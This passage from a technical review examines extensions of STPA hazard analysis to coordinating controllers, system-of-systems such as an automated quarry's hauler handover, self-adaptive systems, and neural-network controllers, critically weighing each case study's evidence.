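2. **Identify factors inside each controller.** Both programs prefer climbing when the aircraft are near the ground.
3. **Identify factors in the way they collaborate.** Each program sends its choice to the other, but neither waits for a reply.
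4. **Identify other causes.** A faulty altitude reading makes one aircraft appear higher than it is, or a crew receives the command too late.

The last stage is largely the same as in ordinary STPA. In the third, which is the main addition, the analyst goes through the nine dynamics to find what could have gone wrong. For transfer of authority, for example, the analyst might ask whether either crew had just taken over from its autopilot and had not yet seen the other aircraft's message.

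A remedy at the third stage can create another UCCA. If each program waits for the other to choose before it acts, both may wait until it is too late (the gap in row 1). A rule could give one aircraft the first choice and have the other act alone if it receives no message within a few seconds. But if the first aircraft chose to climb and its message was lost, the second could climb too. The analyst would have to examine the rule, the time limit and the lost message together.

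Kopeikin also links the results to design decisions, such as who has authority over a command or how a handover works. If engineers later change one of those decisions, these links could help them identify which unsafe combinations to check again.

### How common are these interactions?

Kopeikin and colleagues used the framework to classify 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. Some came from systems already in service, including drone light shows, formation flying and automatic systems that stop an aircraft from hitting the ground. Others came from proposed operations, such as drone swarms, crewed aircraft flying with uncrewed ones, and ground staff assisting an airline pilot who flies alone.

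One of the interactions was between aircraft fitted with ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system. The two ACAS X units coordinate directly with each other, each crew controls its own aircraft, and air traffic controllers are above both crews in the control hierarchy. The illustrative example with a pair of aircraft left out most of these controllers.

In the sample, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those in service, but Kopeikin and colleagues caution that the survey is not a quantitative analysis representative of all systems. Proposals may also look more complex because they include features that designers hope to build but may drop before the system enters service. The survey does show that designers are already working on interactions of this kind. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025)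 describes electric aircraft that take off vertically and divide work between people and automation in unconventional ways. According to the paper, ensuring that these operations are safe requires knowledge from relevant, reproducible research.

### What the case studies found

Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones and found causal factors that were not in a past hazard analysis of the same system. This is the most direct evidence for the extension, but a teamwork specialist taking a second look at a system would probably find something new with any reasonable method. A fairer test would have two separate groups analyze the same system, one with ordinary STPA and the other with STPA-Teaming.

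*System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (Bishop, 2024) applies both ordinary STPA and STPA-Teaming to an early concept for sending data between aircraft by laser. The link needs a clear line of sight and very accurate pointing, so both aircraft have to cooperate to maintain it. The analysis found that communication could be lost through flawed coordination, as well as through component failures and unsafe control within one component. An illustrative UCCA would be that each aircraft waits to detect the other's beam before sending its own, so neither sends one even though both lasers work. The study shows that the method can be useful for losses other than collisions, and before there is a detailed design.

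In a 2024 presentation, Pennington and colleagues put an STPA-Coordination analysis of a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed one, into SysML, a standard language for modelling systems. A safety-analysis extension of SysML let them link losses, UCAs and scenarios in the same model. The modelling took 54 hours. They suggest that the later steps took longer because they required more creativity and knowledge of the system, which software can't easily replace. *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a journal article by the same group, extended this work to teams of humans and autonomous systems.

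The Norwegian drone programme mentioned earlier shows coordination in practice better, because the analysts could watch people at work. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* describes a five-day course with classroom teaching, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Trainees managed up to three drones and switched between two roles. The mission operator assigned tasks and monitored the scene, while the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries. The analysts had voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. They focused on two sessions on 1 February 2024, though strong gusts cut one of them short.

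They found three main coordination problems:

| Coordination elements | What happened | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and roles | Operators sometimes mistook a colleague's suggestion for a command, or the reverse, especially when switching roles. Tasks were late as a result | Show each operator's role and authority on the screen |
| Communication and feedback | Alerts such as "new detection" sometimes came too fast, and operators missed cues or responded late | Filter alerts and put the important ones first |
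| Predictability and common understanding | Operators were unsure which sensor the drones would favour and whether a task would continue | Make the status of tasks and the drones' logic clearer |

The operators followed the training syllabus and operating guidelines in both sessions, so these problems arose without anyone breaking the rules. The drones' fallback procedures also worked reliably when a link dropped or a battery ran low. Making them more reliable would not have removed the separate problem of uncertainty about what the drones would do next.

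Several hazards involved more than one element. Suppose the vehicle operator says "bring drone 2 back" during a burst of alerts, just after the two trainees have switched roles. The mission operator may miss the message, or hear it and take it for a suggestion. Filtering the alerts would address the missed message but not the misunderstanding.

The study also draws the team as a network whose nodes are tasks, such as monitoring or landing, and whose links are information, commands or coordination. A vehicle operator's report that drone 2 has a low battery is an information link, while an instruction to track a vehicle is a command. The network could help an analyst spot a person or program that too many tasks depend on. It could also reveal the ambiguity about authority, because the analyst has to classify each spoken message as information or a command.

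The study claims more for STPA-Coordination than its evidence supports. It says that the analysis achieved a completeness that ad hoc methods could not, and that the resulting constraints and training directly improved coordination. But it does not compare the method with any other, and it gives no measurements from before and after the changes. An experienced instructor might have noticed the confused roles and excessive alerts without the method. The stronger result is that problems that matched the method's coordination elements occurred among real operators in sessions where they followed the rules.

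## Inconsistent views of shared state and changing system structure

The trainees in the Norwegian programme were sometimes unsure what a drone would do next. Machines can also mispredict one another, even when every message between them is accurate when sent. Suppose a truck reports that it is moving normally, then breaks down before another company's truck receives the report. The second truck's process model then shows the first truck as moving when it has stopped. Neither maker would find a fault in its own product, because the report was true when sent and the second truck read it correctly.

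Manufacturers may also assume different things about what a machine should report. *Defining a Method to Perform Effective Hazard Analysis for a Directed SoS* (Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, 2018) describes machines that change state for internal reasons while other machines operate as if the state were unchanged. For example, a machine's designers may not have considered whether it should report its position while in repair mode. Another manufacturer's software might then keep the last position it received, or drop the machine from its map.

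"SoS" stands for system of systems, a group of independently managed systems that cooperate on something none of them could do alone.

### Handing over a hauler

The team, from Volvo Construction Equipment and Mälardalen University in Sweden, worked on an automated quarry. Up to eight driverless haulers carry crushed rock from one crusher to another. A server called fleet control assigns their missions and manages traffic. A person can take over a single hauler by remote control, for example to remove it for repair.

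Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat (2019), in *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*, applied STPA to this takeover. The operator asks fleet control for a hauler. If fleet control grants the request, it sends the hauler an "approve checkout" message, and the hauler starts to respond to the remote. When the operator returns the hauler, fleet control sends it a "take control back" message.

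The analysis found 15 unsafe control actions. In one, fleet control sends "approve checkout" during normal operation, so the hauler may keep moving with no controller connected. The team rated a late request from the operator as harmless because it would at worst frustrate the operator.

They then argued that STPA can miss three kinds of problem in a system of systems:

- **Inconsistent states:** two machines have different records of who controls a hauler.
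- **Communication deadlocks:** each message looks correct, but together they leave the machines waiting for each other.
- **Unreachable safe states:** the design includes a safe state, but a machine cannot get to it from its current one.

### A sequence that ends in a hazard

In the team's example, an operator gives a hauler back by mistake and immediately asks for it again. The table expands this into an illustrative sequence, which assumes that the remote connects as soon as fleet control grants a request.

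| Event | Remote control | Fleet control's record | Hauler's mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Connected | Remote | Remote |
| 1. The operator gives the hauler back, and fleet control sends "take control back" | Disconnected | Fleet | Remote |
| 2. The operator asks for it again. Fleet control agrees and sends "approve checkout" | Connected | Remote | Remote |
| 3. "Approve checkout" arrives first. The hauler is already in remote mode, so nothing changes | Connected | Remote | Remote |
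| 4. The delayed "take control back" arrives | Connected | Remote | Automatic |

Both commands were correct when fleet control sent them. But the hauler ends up in automatic mode while the operator and fleet control both treat it as being under remote control. If it resumes a stored mission, it could drive into an operator standing beside it who expects it to stay still.

The hauler may also be difficult to stop. The remote has an emergency button for the hauler connected to it, and the control room has one for the haulers connected to fleet control. This hauler no longer responds to the remote, and fleet control does not list it in the fleet, so both buttons may fail to stop it.

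A network that always delivered messages in order would prevent this outcome. But the hauler would still briefly stay in automatic mode after the operator regained control, until "approve checkout" arrived.

An analyst examining one control action at a time could still find such cases, because "out of order" is one of STPA's standard prompts. The analyst could write the UCA "fleet control's order to take the hauler back takes effect after the operator has regained control". Baumgart and colleagues' claim that this approach makes such cases impossible to find is therefore too strong. Their published table covers two of the messages and has no timing entry for "approve checkout", where a similar question would arise. The sequence would, however, be easier to find if the analyst wrote down the states of all three machines, which an ordinary control structure does not show.

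### Checking consistency with Petri nets

To track the states, the team used Petri nets, which are diagrams of how a system moves between conditions. A Petri net has four parts:

- **Places**, drawn as circles, represent conditions, such as "hauler in remote mode".
- **Tokens**, drawn as dots inside the places, show which conditions currently hold.
- **Transitions**, drawn as rectangles, represent events.
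- **Arrows** link places to transitions and transitions to places.

A transition can occur only when its input places contain enough tokens. When it occurs, it removes those tokens and puts new ones in its output places. For example, "switch to automatic" could need one token in "hauler in remote mode" and another in "take control back sent". It would then remove both and put one in "hauler in automatic mode". In a timed Petri net, a transition also takes a set time, which can represent a message delay.

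The team's check has three steps:

1. Draw a separate net for each machine, leaving open the transitions that other machines trigger.
2. Join the nets, and adjust the number of tokens that each transition uses and each place can hold until the normal workflow runs correctly.
3. Simulate the joined net with different delays and look for unintended behaviour.

In one simulation, the hauler had tokens in both "automatic" and "remote". A real hauler cannot be in both modes, but the team investigated the result and traced it to a mismatch between the hauler's state and fleet control's. This mismatch could make fleet control send conflicting commands. The team could also trigger the problem by delaying messages to the hauler.

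A consistency rule can make the search more precise. As an illustration, let A be the number of tokens in "hauler in automatic mode" and C the number in "remote connected". The rule is:

A + C ≤ 1

In the sequence above, the sum starts at 1, falls to 0 when the operator gives the hauler back, returns to 1, and reaches 2 when the late message arrives. A sum of 2 breaks the rule. A sum of 0 means the remote has disconnected but the hauler has not yet switched to automatic. The designers can't require the sum to always be exactly 1, because messages take time and the two machines switch at different moments. They have to allow a sum of 0 and make it safe, for example by keeping the hauler still and both emergency buttons active until the handover is complete.

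The results go back into STPA's fourth step as causes of loss scenarios, and engineers can derive constraints from them. The team suggests extra states, safe states, and feedback for critical messages. For example, fleet control could refuse a new request until the hauler confirms that it is in automatic mode. The hauler could also reject any command older than the last one it received, much as the drone fleet controller could reject approvals of old plans. But if the confirmation is lost, the operator may never regain control, so the wait for it needs a time limit, followed by a safe state.

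The team's Petri-net model covered only one hauler with two modes, and they found it hard to show that the joined net was correct because the adjustments in the second step can introduce errors. Simulation can also miss bad sequences that it never runs. The computation needed to check every state grows quickly with the number of haulers. If a hauler, its remote and fleet control's record of it have two states each, one hauler gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Eight haulers with a remote each give 8^8, or about 16.8 million, before counting messages in transit.

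The order of messages is also a design choice. *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?* (Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, 2021) compares two versions of the takeover, using a mixture of FMEA and HAZOP instead of STPA. In the first, the remote asks fleet control, which releases the hauler and tells the remote that it may connect. In the second, the remote asks the hauler, which asks fleet control to release it. The second version needs fewer messages, but a faulty hauler could check itself out of the fleet without a request from the remote. In both versions, the hauler can leave fleet control before the remote connects, and in the worst case it then has no emergency stop. If the remote connects too early, two controllers may direct the hauler at once.

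### Vehicles that drive together

Cooperating vehicles on a public road may have no common server that records what each one is doing. In *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving*, Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues (2016) applied STPA to a control module for such vehicles. Their university, KTH in Stockholm, was entering an electric research car and a Scania truck in a competition for ten university teams. The vehicles had to coordinate by radio to merge two convoys, cross a T-junction, and give way to an ambulance.

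The control structure covers the module inside one vehicle:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Router | Exchanges messages with other vehicles and roadside equipment |
| Perception | Combines these messages with sensor data to estimate where the vehicles are and how they are moving |
| World model | Stores the estimates and messages |
| Supervisory controller | Makes the main decisions and chooses which driving program to activate |
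| Driving programs | Send target values to the vehicle's low-level controls |
| Driver's interface | Shows information to the driver and takes the driver's input |

The team listed seven hazards. Five are inadequate distances to other vehicles or objects, and the other two are accelerating and braking too hard. They found 98 UCAs in nine control loops. In one, the supervisory controller activates cooperative cruise control without specifying which vehicle to follow. The cruise control then has no target for its speed, so the vehicle may come too close to others ahead, behind or beside it. In one loss scenario for this UCA, radio communication and perception fail together, so the vehicle has a wrong model of its surroundings and does not receive the messages that could correct it.

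That scenario depends on two failures, but a late message alone can also cause a collision. Suppose two trucks travel at 80 km/h, about 22 metres per second, and can brake equally hard. If the truck behind starts to brake half a second after the one in front, it travels about 11 metres further before stopping. With a gap of 10 metres, the trucks would collide even if the message was accurate and both sets of brakes worked. This matters more with radio links because they let vehicles follow more closely than they safely could with sensors alone.

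All nine loops are inside the vehicle, and other vehicles appear only as sources and recipients of messages. This scope suits a team that can change only its own module, but the diagram cannot show that two vehicles are each waiting for the other to open a gap. Finding such unsafe combinations requires a diagram that includes both vehicles' controllers.

Swedish researchers took this wider view of platoons, in which trucks follow a lead vehicle closely and control their speed automatically. A pre-study report published by Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, argues that suppliers cannot guarantee a platoon's safety by each analysing their own product, because safety depends heavily on how the vehicles interact. Axelsson, describing platooning research with the Swedish truck industry, explains how analysing the whole platoon leads to requirements for each truck. The analysts work out which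 feedback loops would keep the trucks' behaviour within safe limits, which can show that the trucks need new sensors or must exchange more information. Each maker can then implement its truck's requirements using the industry's usual safety standards.

### Systems that change while running

A platoon's control structure changes whenever a truck joins or leaves, and a quarry's can change from one day to the next. In *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat (2020) list changes that may invalidate an earlier safety argument, including new routes, different weather, more or fewer machines, and software updates. They also warn about vehicles unknown to the system, such as a rescue team's truck entering the area where the haulers drive.

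A self-adaptive system alters its own behaviour or structure in response to changes in itself or its surroundings. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) extends STPA to cover such systems during their design. It separates the managed system, which does the work, from the managing system, which changes how the managed system does it. In a water heater, for example, the managed system heats the water, and the managing system adjusts how strongly the heater responds to the temperature.

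Earlier methods mostly looked for hazards in the managed system and assumed that the managing system would make its changes correctly. Diemert and Weber include both. After the usual first step of STPA, the analyst builds the control structure in seven stages:

1. Draw the managing and managed systems, with the changes that one can make and the values it monitors.
2. Divide the managed system into controllers and processes, with sensors and actuators if needed.
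3. Add outside influences, such as other controllers or the weather.
4. Add probes, which collect data for the managing system, and effectors, which apply its changes.
5. Divide the managing system into a monitor, an analyser, a planner and an executor.
6. Add a shared store of knowledge, which serves as the process model for all four.
7. Add any people or programs that can alter the managing system, for instance by changing its goals.

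The monitor updates the shared knowledge, the analyser works out which changes are possible, the planner chooses one, and the executor carries it out. Engineers call this design MAPE-K, after the initials of its five parts.

The analyst next classifies each adaptation by its effect on safety. The adaptation's class determines the minimum the analyst must consider when looking for UCAs and loss scenarios.

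| Type | Adaptation | Examples of what to consider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not affect safety functions | A probe requests so much data that a controller runs out of processing time |
| I | Chooses from options that are safe in all conditions | The managing system applies an option that is not on the list, or something corrupts the list |
| II | Chooses from options that are each safe only in certain conditions | The managing system applies an option in the wrong conditions because its knowledge is out of date |
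| III | Uses options that engineers could not define or prove safe in advance | The system switches to a fail-safe setting too late or not at all, or its goals conflict |

The water heater is Type II because its safe settings depend on current conditions, including how fast water flows in. In one UCA, the monitor records a change in the flow late. The analyser then assesses conditions using data that, as with the hauler, was once correct but is now out of date. As a result, the managing system may select settings that overheat the water.

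The extension also finds hazards in which the managing system does nothing. One of Diemert and Weber's examples is a wireless sensor network that reports incidents to security staff. Interference prevents some sensors from sending data, so the network needs a new configuration. The analyser offers several, but the goals in the shared knowledge conflict, and the planner cannot find a configuration that satisfies them all. It therefore produces no plan, the network stays as it is, and the staff receive no report of the next incident.

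Diemert and Weber tried the method on designs for three systems:

| System | Type | Hazards | UCAs | Loss scenarios | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Sensor network | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Underwater vehicle | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

Diemert and Weber made up the water heater example for simplicity and took the other two examples from published research. The scenario counts are low partly because they wrote only one or two scenarios for each UCA. The trials show that analysts can apply the method, but Diemert and Weber did not test whether it finds more than ordinary STPA or whether different analysts would get similar results. The method also applies only to systems built on the MAPE-K design.

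### Extending or redrawing the diagram

Baumgart and colleagues (2019) describe STPA as essentially suited to "static monolithic systems". Diemert and Weber partly address this limitation by treating the source of change as another controller, while keeping all four steps of STPA. Kopeikin's extension also partly addresses it by including changes in team membership. In *Towards Safe and Secure Systems of Systems*, Kobetski and Axelsson tried STAMP on an automotive system of systems and judged it a promising basis for analysing groups whose members change.

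Analysts can also redraw the control structure for each new configuration. *Assessing an automated mining operation with STPA* supports doing this for occasional changes. It reports that STPA appears to help engineers assess planned modifications and reassess existing systems. It also proposes indicating a machine's operating mode more clearly, which would help people at the site as well as other machines.

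Redrawing the control structure is much less practical when the system changes often. According to the SUCCESS Project Team (2020), who continued the quarry research, engineers who reconfigure a site must revisit the whole control structure and repeat the search for UCAs, which would take "huge efforts". The Mälardalen team had already struggled to complete STPA and FMEA analyses of the quarry because of the work involved. The number of possible diagrams also grows quickly with the number of machines. If ten machines can each be present or absent, there are 2^10 = 1,024 configurations. Analysts could group many of these, but only after showing that the differences do not affect safety.

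Even a complete set of diagrams would leave out the changes from one configuration to another. The quarry can be safe with the hauler under either fleet control or remote control, yet the hazard arises while control passes from one to the other. A better approach is to treat "admit a hauler", "release a hauler" and "change a route" as control actions and check each for UCAs. For example, fleet control might admit a hauler before the hauler has received the current map. The analyst can then cover many configurations at once by asking what must be true before any machine joins.

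The Mälardalen team's 2018 paper proposes a version of STPA that takes less work. The analyst models each machine as a single box, uses written use cases to decide which signals matter, and makes an extra check for simultaneous changes. This check pointed to possible problems when two parties try to change the same machine's state. The drawback is that a single box hides how a machine handles incoming commands. That detail matters in the hauler sequence, because a hauler that rejected old commands would have stayed in remote mode.

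Designers can also choose constraints that apply in every configuration. The SUCCESS team used virtual boundaries, called geofences, to keep haulers out of certain areas, and allowed only one hauler at a loading point at a time. The boundaries still restrict a hauler that loses contact with the server, and the loading rule works whether there are three haulers or eight. Such rules reduce output somewhat, since haulers may have to queue or take longer routes.

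Such a rule is useful only if someone has identified the hazard, and the SUCCESS team found that a control structure does not directly reveal hazards that arise when machines are physically close or share a resource. Two haulers that exchange no messages may have no arrow between them, even when they are close together. Software updates add uncertainty because makers rarely limit how much an update may change a machine's behaviour. Baumgart and colleagues (2020) accept that engineers cannot consider in advance every grouping of machines that cooperate without a central server. These machines may have to negotiate safe conditions while they are running.

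## Learned controllers without a full specification

An analyst who wants to know why one of the quarry's haulers changed mode can read the rules that engineers wrote for it. For a controller trained on data, which has no such rules, the analyst can still use STPA to state what the controller must not do, but STPA helps much less in explaining why the controller might do it.

### What STPA assumes about a controller

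An analyst using STPA expects to find out what actions a controller can issue, what its process model contains, how it chooses an action, and what it is supposed to do. Most of these are hard to establish for a neural network, a program that passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations using numbers, called weights, set by training. The table compares an ordinary autobrake with an imaginary one that uses a neural network.

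| What the analyst needs | Ordinary autobrake | Autobrake using a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Control actions | A short list, such as "brake" and "release" | The same list, because the outputs go to the same brakes |
| Process model | Named variables, such as "on the ground" | Numbers spread through the network, often with no single one that means "on the ground" |
| Decision rules | Written conditions | Weights, which produce an output but give no reason for it |
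| Specification | A written document | Training examples or a reward |

Only the first row carries over unchanged. The last row is the most serious problem, because without a full specification an analyst can't check whether the controller's intended behaviour is safe. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Engineers have to assume that the component will respond sensibly to inputs between the examples, but sometimes it doesn't. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Nobody had specified that rule, and test photographs with the same pattern would not have exposed it.

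Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training searches for a policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, that maximises the expected total reward:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E is the average over many runs, r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and γ, usually just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. This average fits poorly with STPA's worst-case approach. Suppose a cautious policy earns 90 on every flight, while a faster one earns 100 on 99 flights out of 100 and crashes on the other, earning −500. The faster policy averages 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 500 = 94, so training favours it. A crash penalty above 900 would reverse the preference, but the designers would have to think of each hazard and choose a suitable penalty for it.

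Human controllers are opaque too, and STPA has always covered them. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists the causes analysts commonly consider for a human operator: poor feedback, a wrong mental model, and errors in outside information such as procedures. An analyst can ask a pilot what they believed, and can draw on research into how people miss changes. A flight-control network can also receive poor feedback, but an analyst can't question it, and research on people would not predict an error like the one about snow.

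### Writing UCAs from outside

To write a UCA, the analyst needs the controller's outputs, the actual state of the system and the hazards. None of these depends on how the controller works inside. "The autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff" is a UCA for both autobrakes in the table and gives the same constraint for each.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives UCAs of this kind for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. In the test, a neural network would send pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands to a wingman, an aircraft that joins a lead aircraft and flies in formation with it. In the main UCA, the network sends a command that would bring the aircraft too close together, cause a loss of control, take the wingman out of its permitted airspace, or harm the pilot or aircraft. Other UCAs cover commands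 that are missing, too early or too late.

The analysis gives only one cause for the main UCA, "training that does not consider safety constraints". The wingman also has conventional software that checks the network's commands and can change them. For the matching UCA by that software, the team lists nine causes, including a faulty position report, a mismatch of units and a transmission error. The difference is partly deliberate, since the design relies on the conventional software for safety and the team had less reason to investigate the network. It also arises because the analysts can work out how a wrong unit would lead to a wrong command, but have no similar way to work through the network's weights.

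A more specific loss scenario might be that the lead turned right in nearly all the training flights, so the network handles left turns badly even with accurate position data. An analyst could think of this and ask for more left turns in training, but could not tell from the design whether the network has this flaw or which other gaps in the training matter more. The scenario is therefore little more specific than "flawed process model", and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to stop there.

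### Looking inside the network

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, reviewed how analysts had applied STPA to systems that use machine learning. They started with 144 papers and kept 31. Their table of these papers gives the following counts:

| Feature | Papers out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Changed STPA or combined it with another method | 17 |
| Studied autonomous road vehicles | 11 |
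| Considered security as well as safety | 5 |
| Produced test cases as well as requirements | 4 |
| Modelled the system's development as well as its operation | 2 |
| Modelled anything smaller than a whole component | 0 |

The search terms also included robotics and autonomous systems in general, and the systems covered in the 31 papers include an automatic crane and a smart television. Far fewer than 31 papers may therefore have examined a trained component closely.

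Qi and colleagues treat the last two rows as gaps. A fault in a learned component may come from its data, training or architecture, and watching the component fail in service may not reveal the cause. They propose DeepSTPA, an extension that keeps STPA's steps but adds to the control structure in two directions.

The first addition puts the developers and four stages of development in the diagram: preparing the data, training the model, evaluating it and deploying it. With reinforcement learning, the first stage becomes preparing the simulated environment and the reward. The second addition divides the network into its layers to show how each one processes the data.

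They demonstrated DeepSTPA on automatic emergency braking for a car, using a network trained by reinforcement learning. It estimates the future reward of each possible action, called its Q-value, and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. The study gives five example UCAs:

| Level | UCA |
|---|---|
| Development | The reward function is incomplete |
| Development | A training setting is wrong |
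| Whole component | The braking component does not provide the correct action signal |
| Layer | A layer that extracts features from the input looks at areas that are too large or too far apart, so it extracts too little information |
| Layer | The highest estimated Q-value differs from the true one |

An analyst using standard STPA would readily find the third entry. The others are useful as prompts, but most are closer to causes than to control actions, and none includes the context in which it would be hazardous. To act on "the reward function is incomplete", a developer would need something more specific, such as "the developer provides a reward function for training when it has no penalty for braking late for a pedestrian". The layer entries are harder to make specific because the study does not trace a layer's settings to a particular failure to brake. An engineer could therefore change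 the layer without knowing whether the car had become safer.

Missing context also affects the remedies. One of the study's requirements is to balance exploration (trying new actions) against using the best action known so far. The study suggests the ε-greedy approach, in which the program takes a random action in a small fraction of cases. This helps during training, but in a car on the road it could make the emergency brake act at random. The requirement therefore has to say that exploration stops before the network enters service.

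Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with another team's standard STPA of emergency braking. They rated DeepSTPA as more comprehensive in finding hazards and causes, but also as more difficult and more expensive. The ratings are qualitative, and Qi and colleagues were judging their own method. The baseline diagram covered only the system in operation, so a diagram that also covered development was bound to contain more control actions. Standard STPA can cover development too. Leveson's general diagram includes it, and Crombie and Byrne drew the training of a language-processing system as a separate loop. DeepSTPA's layers are a newer idea than including development, and the evidence for them is weaker.

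Researchers can also prove mathematically how a network behaves. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports an exhaustive analysis of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft in level flight. The analysis found a case in which a network advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, then unsafely advised a descent at the same rate. Testing might never have found this case. But a proof requires a precise statement of what counts as safe, which is easier to write for the distance between two aircraft than for recognising a pedestrian. The National Academies also say that formal methods for certifying a network's resistance to altered images do not scale to large networks.

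### Testing a learned drone controller

If analysts can't find the causes of a UCA by inspecting the network, they can try to provoke it. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA in this way for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. STPA-RL, a different method despite the similar name, uses reinforcement learning to help analysts search for loss scenarios.

The case study is a simulated drone that has to deliver a package in a forest. It must fly no faster than 15 m/s, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver within 0.5 metres of the target. A single network controls the whole flight. The analysis has six stages:

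1. Define losses, hazards and constraints, as in ordinary STPA.
2. Divide the mission into subtasks.
3. Train the network on the whole mission, then evaluate it on each subtask.
4. Write UCAs for each subtask.
5. Vary the conditions, and study the flights that go wrong to find loss scenarios.
6. Set limits on where the drone may operate, or change the training and repeat the analysis from the second stage.

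The second stage replaces the control structure with a division of the mission by time. Because one network does everything, a diagram has no separate boxes for navigation and obstacle avoidance, and analysing every combination of state and action at once would be far too much work. Senczyszyn and colleagues studied successful flights and identified three subtasks: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

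This makes the analysis manageable, but it can hide hazards that arise between subtasks. In the obstacle test, the drone always starts at a fixed distance from the tree. On a real mission, the previous phase might leave it approaching faster or at an awkward angle. The quarry's hauler was also most dangerous when switching modes.

The paper reports the obstacle subtask in detail and gives four UCAs for it:

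| Type | UCA |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The network does not avoid an obstacle that the drone is approaching |
| Provided | The network makes an avoidance manoeuvre when there is no obstacle |
| Wrong timing or order | The network starts to avoid the obstacle too late |
| Wrong duration | The network does not avoid the obstacle strongly enough |

The network only sends a stream of flight commands, and "avoid an obstacle" is the analysts' name for a stretch of the resulting behaviour. Someone has to decide from the recorded flight whether a small turn was a weak avoidance manoeuvre or none at all. The last entry also describes strength rather than duration, and Leveson and Thomas place strength under "provided". The table has no entry for avoiding a real obstacle too strongly, although the team later attributes crashes in wind to both commands that were too weak and commands that were too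 strong.

For the fifth stage, the method lists eight kinds of disturbance. Three affect the sensors (noise, blocked view and delay), two affect the motors (noise and slow response), and three affect the surroundings (wind, fog and moving obstacles). The published results cover only wind and a different arrangement of trees, not late or missing sensor data, which are the faults that matter most in an analysis of information flows.

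Testing all eight disturbances together at five settings each would involve 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, or about 7.8 million flights at 20 flights per combination. Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed grid with a search that concentrates on risky regions. *BEACON* (2024) presents an automated search of this general kind. One of its test cases is a neural network that holds a magnet in the air, with eight sources of uncertainty. The search looks for conditions in which the magnet rises above 3.9 mm or takes more than two seconds to settle at a new position. These limits must be written in a formal notation before the search starts, and an STPA could supply them by identifying which states are hazardous.

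### What the drone results support

The team trained the network for 20 million time steps and recorded how often it got past a single tree in different winds. The third column below adds a 95% Wilson confidence interval, assuming 20 flights at each wind level. The paper reports 20 flights for calm air and for the 9 m/s wind.

| Wind | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84–100% |
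| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 84–100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 76–99% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 34–74% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 22–61% |

Strong wind clearly makes the drone less safe, but 20 flights are too few to show much more than that. At 9 m/s, 11 successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about one in three to three in four. The results for 9 and 18 m/s overlap too much to establish a difference. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90% of flights, and the interval of 70–97% overlaps with the one for a single tree. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of more than one in ten. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 successful flights in a row.

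The 18 m/s wind is also faster than the drone's speed limit. If that limit applies to airspeed, no controller could hold the drone in place, and some of the failures would come from the drone's physical limits rather than its training.

A larger problem is how the study defines success. In calm air with one tree, the drone got past the tree every time but broke the 0.25-metre minimum separation, which the analysis itself lists as a hazard. Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the network is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with winds of up to 4.5 m/s, although one flight in 20 did not succeed at that wind speed. By the definitions in their first stage, the network is not safe even without wind, because STPA is meant to prevent the hazardous state whether or not a crash follows.

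The team did measure how close the drone came, using a penalty for flying inside the limit:

Penalty = −5 × (0.25 − distance) / 0.25

A drone 0.10 metres from a tree receives a penalty of −5 × 0.15 / 0.25 = −3, while one at the limit receives 0. Designers would have learned more from a table of these penalties or of the smallest distances than from the success rate, because the table would separate near misses from flights that kept their distance.

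As a result of the sixth stage, the team added 3 million training steps at each wind level and changed the reward to penalise flying too close to obstacles. The paper does not report the results of this retraining, so it does not show whether the cycle of analysis and retraining works. The drone study also did not run a standard evaluation for comparison, and engineers who tested the drone in wind would probably have found the same weakness.

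RL-STPA also lacks one of STPA's advantages, which is that engineers can start the analysis before they build anything. With RL-STPA, they need a trained network and a simulator before they can look for loss scenarios, and the scenarios they find are only as realistic as the simulator.

### Constraining the output

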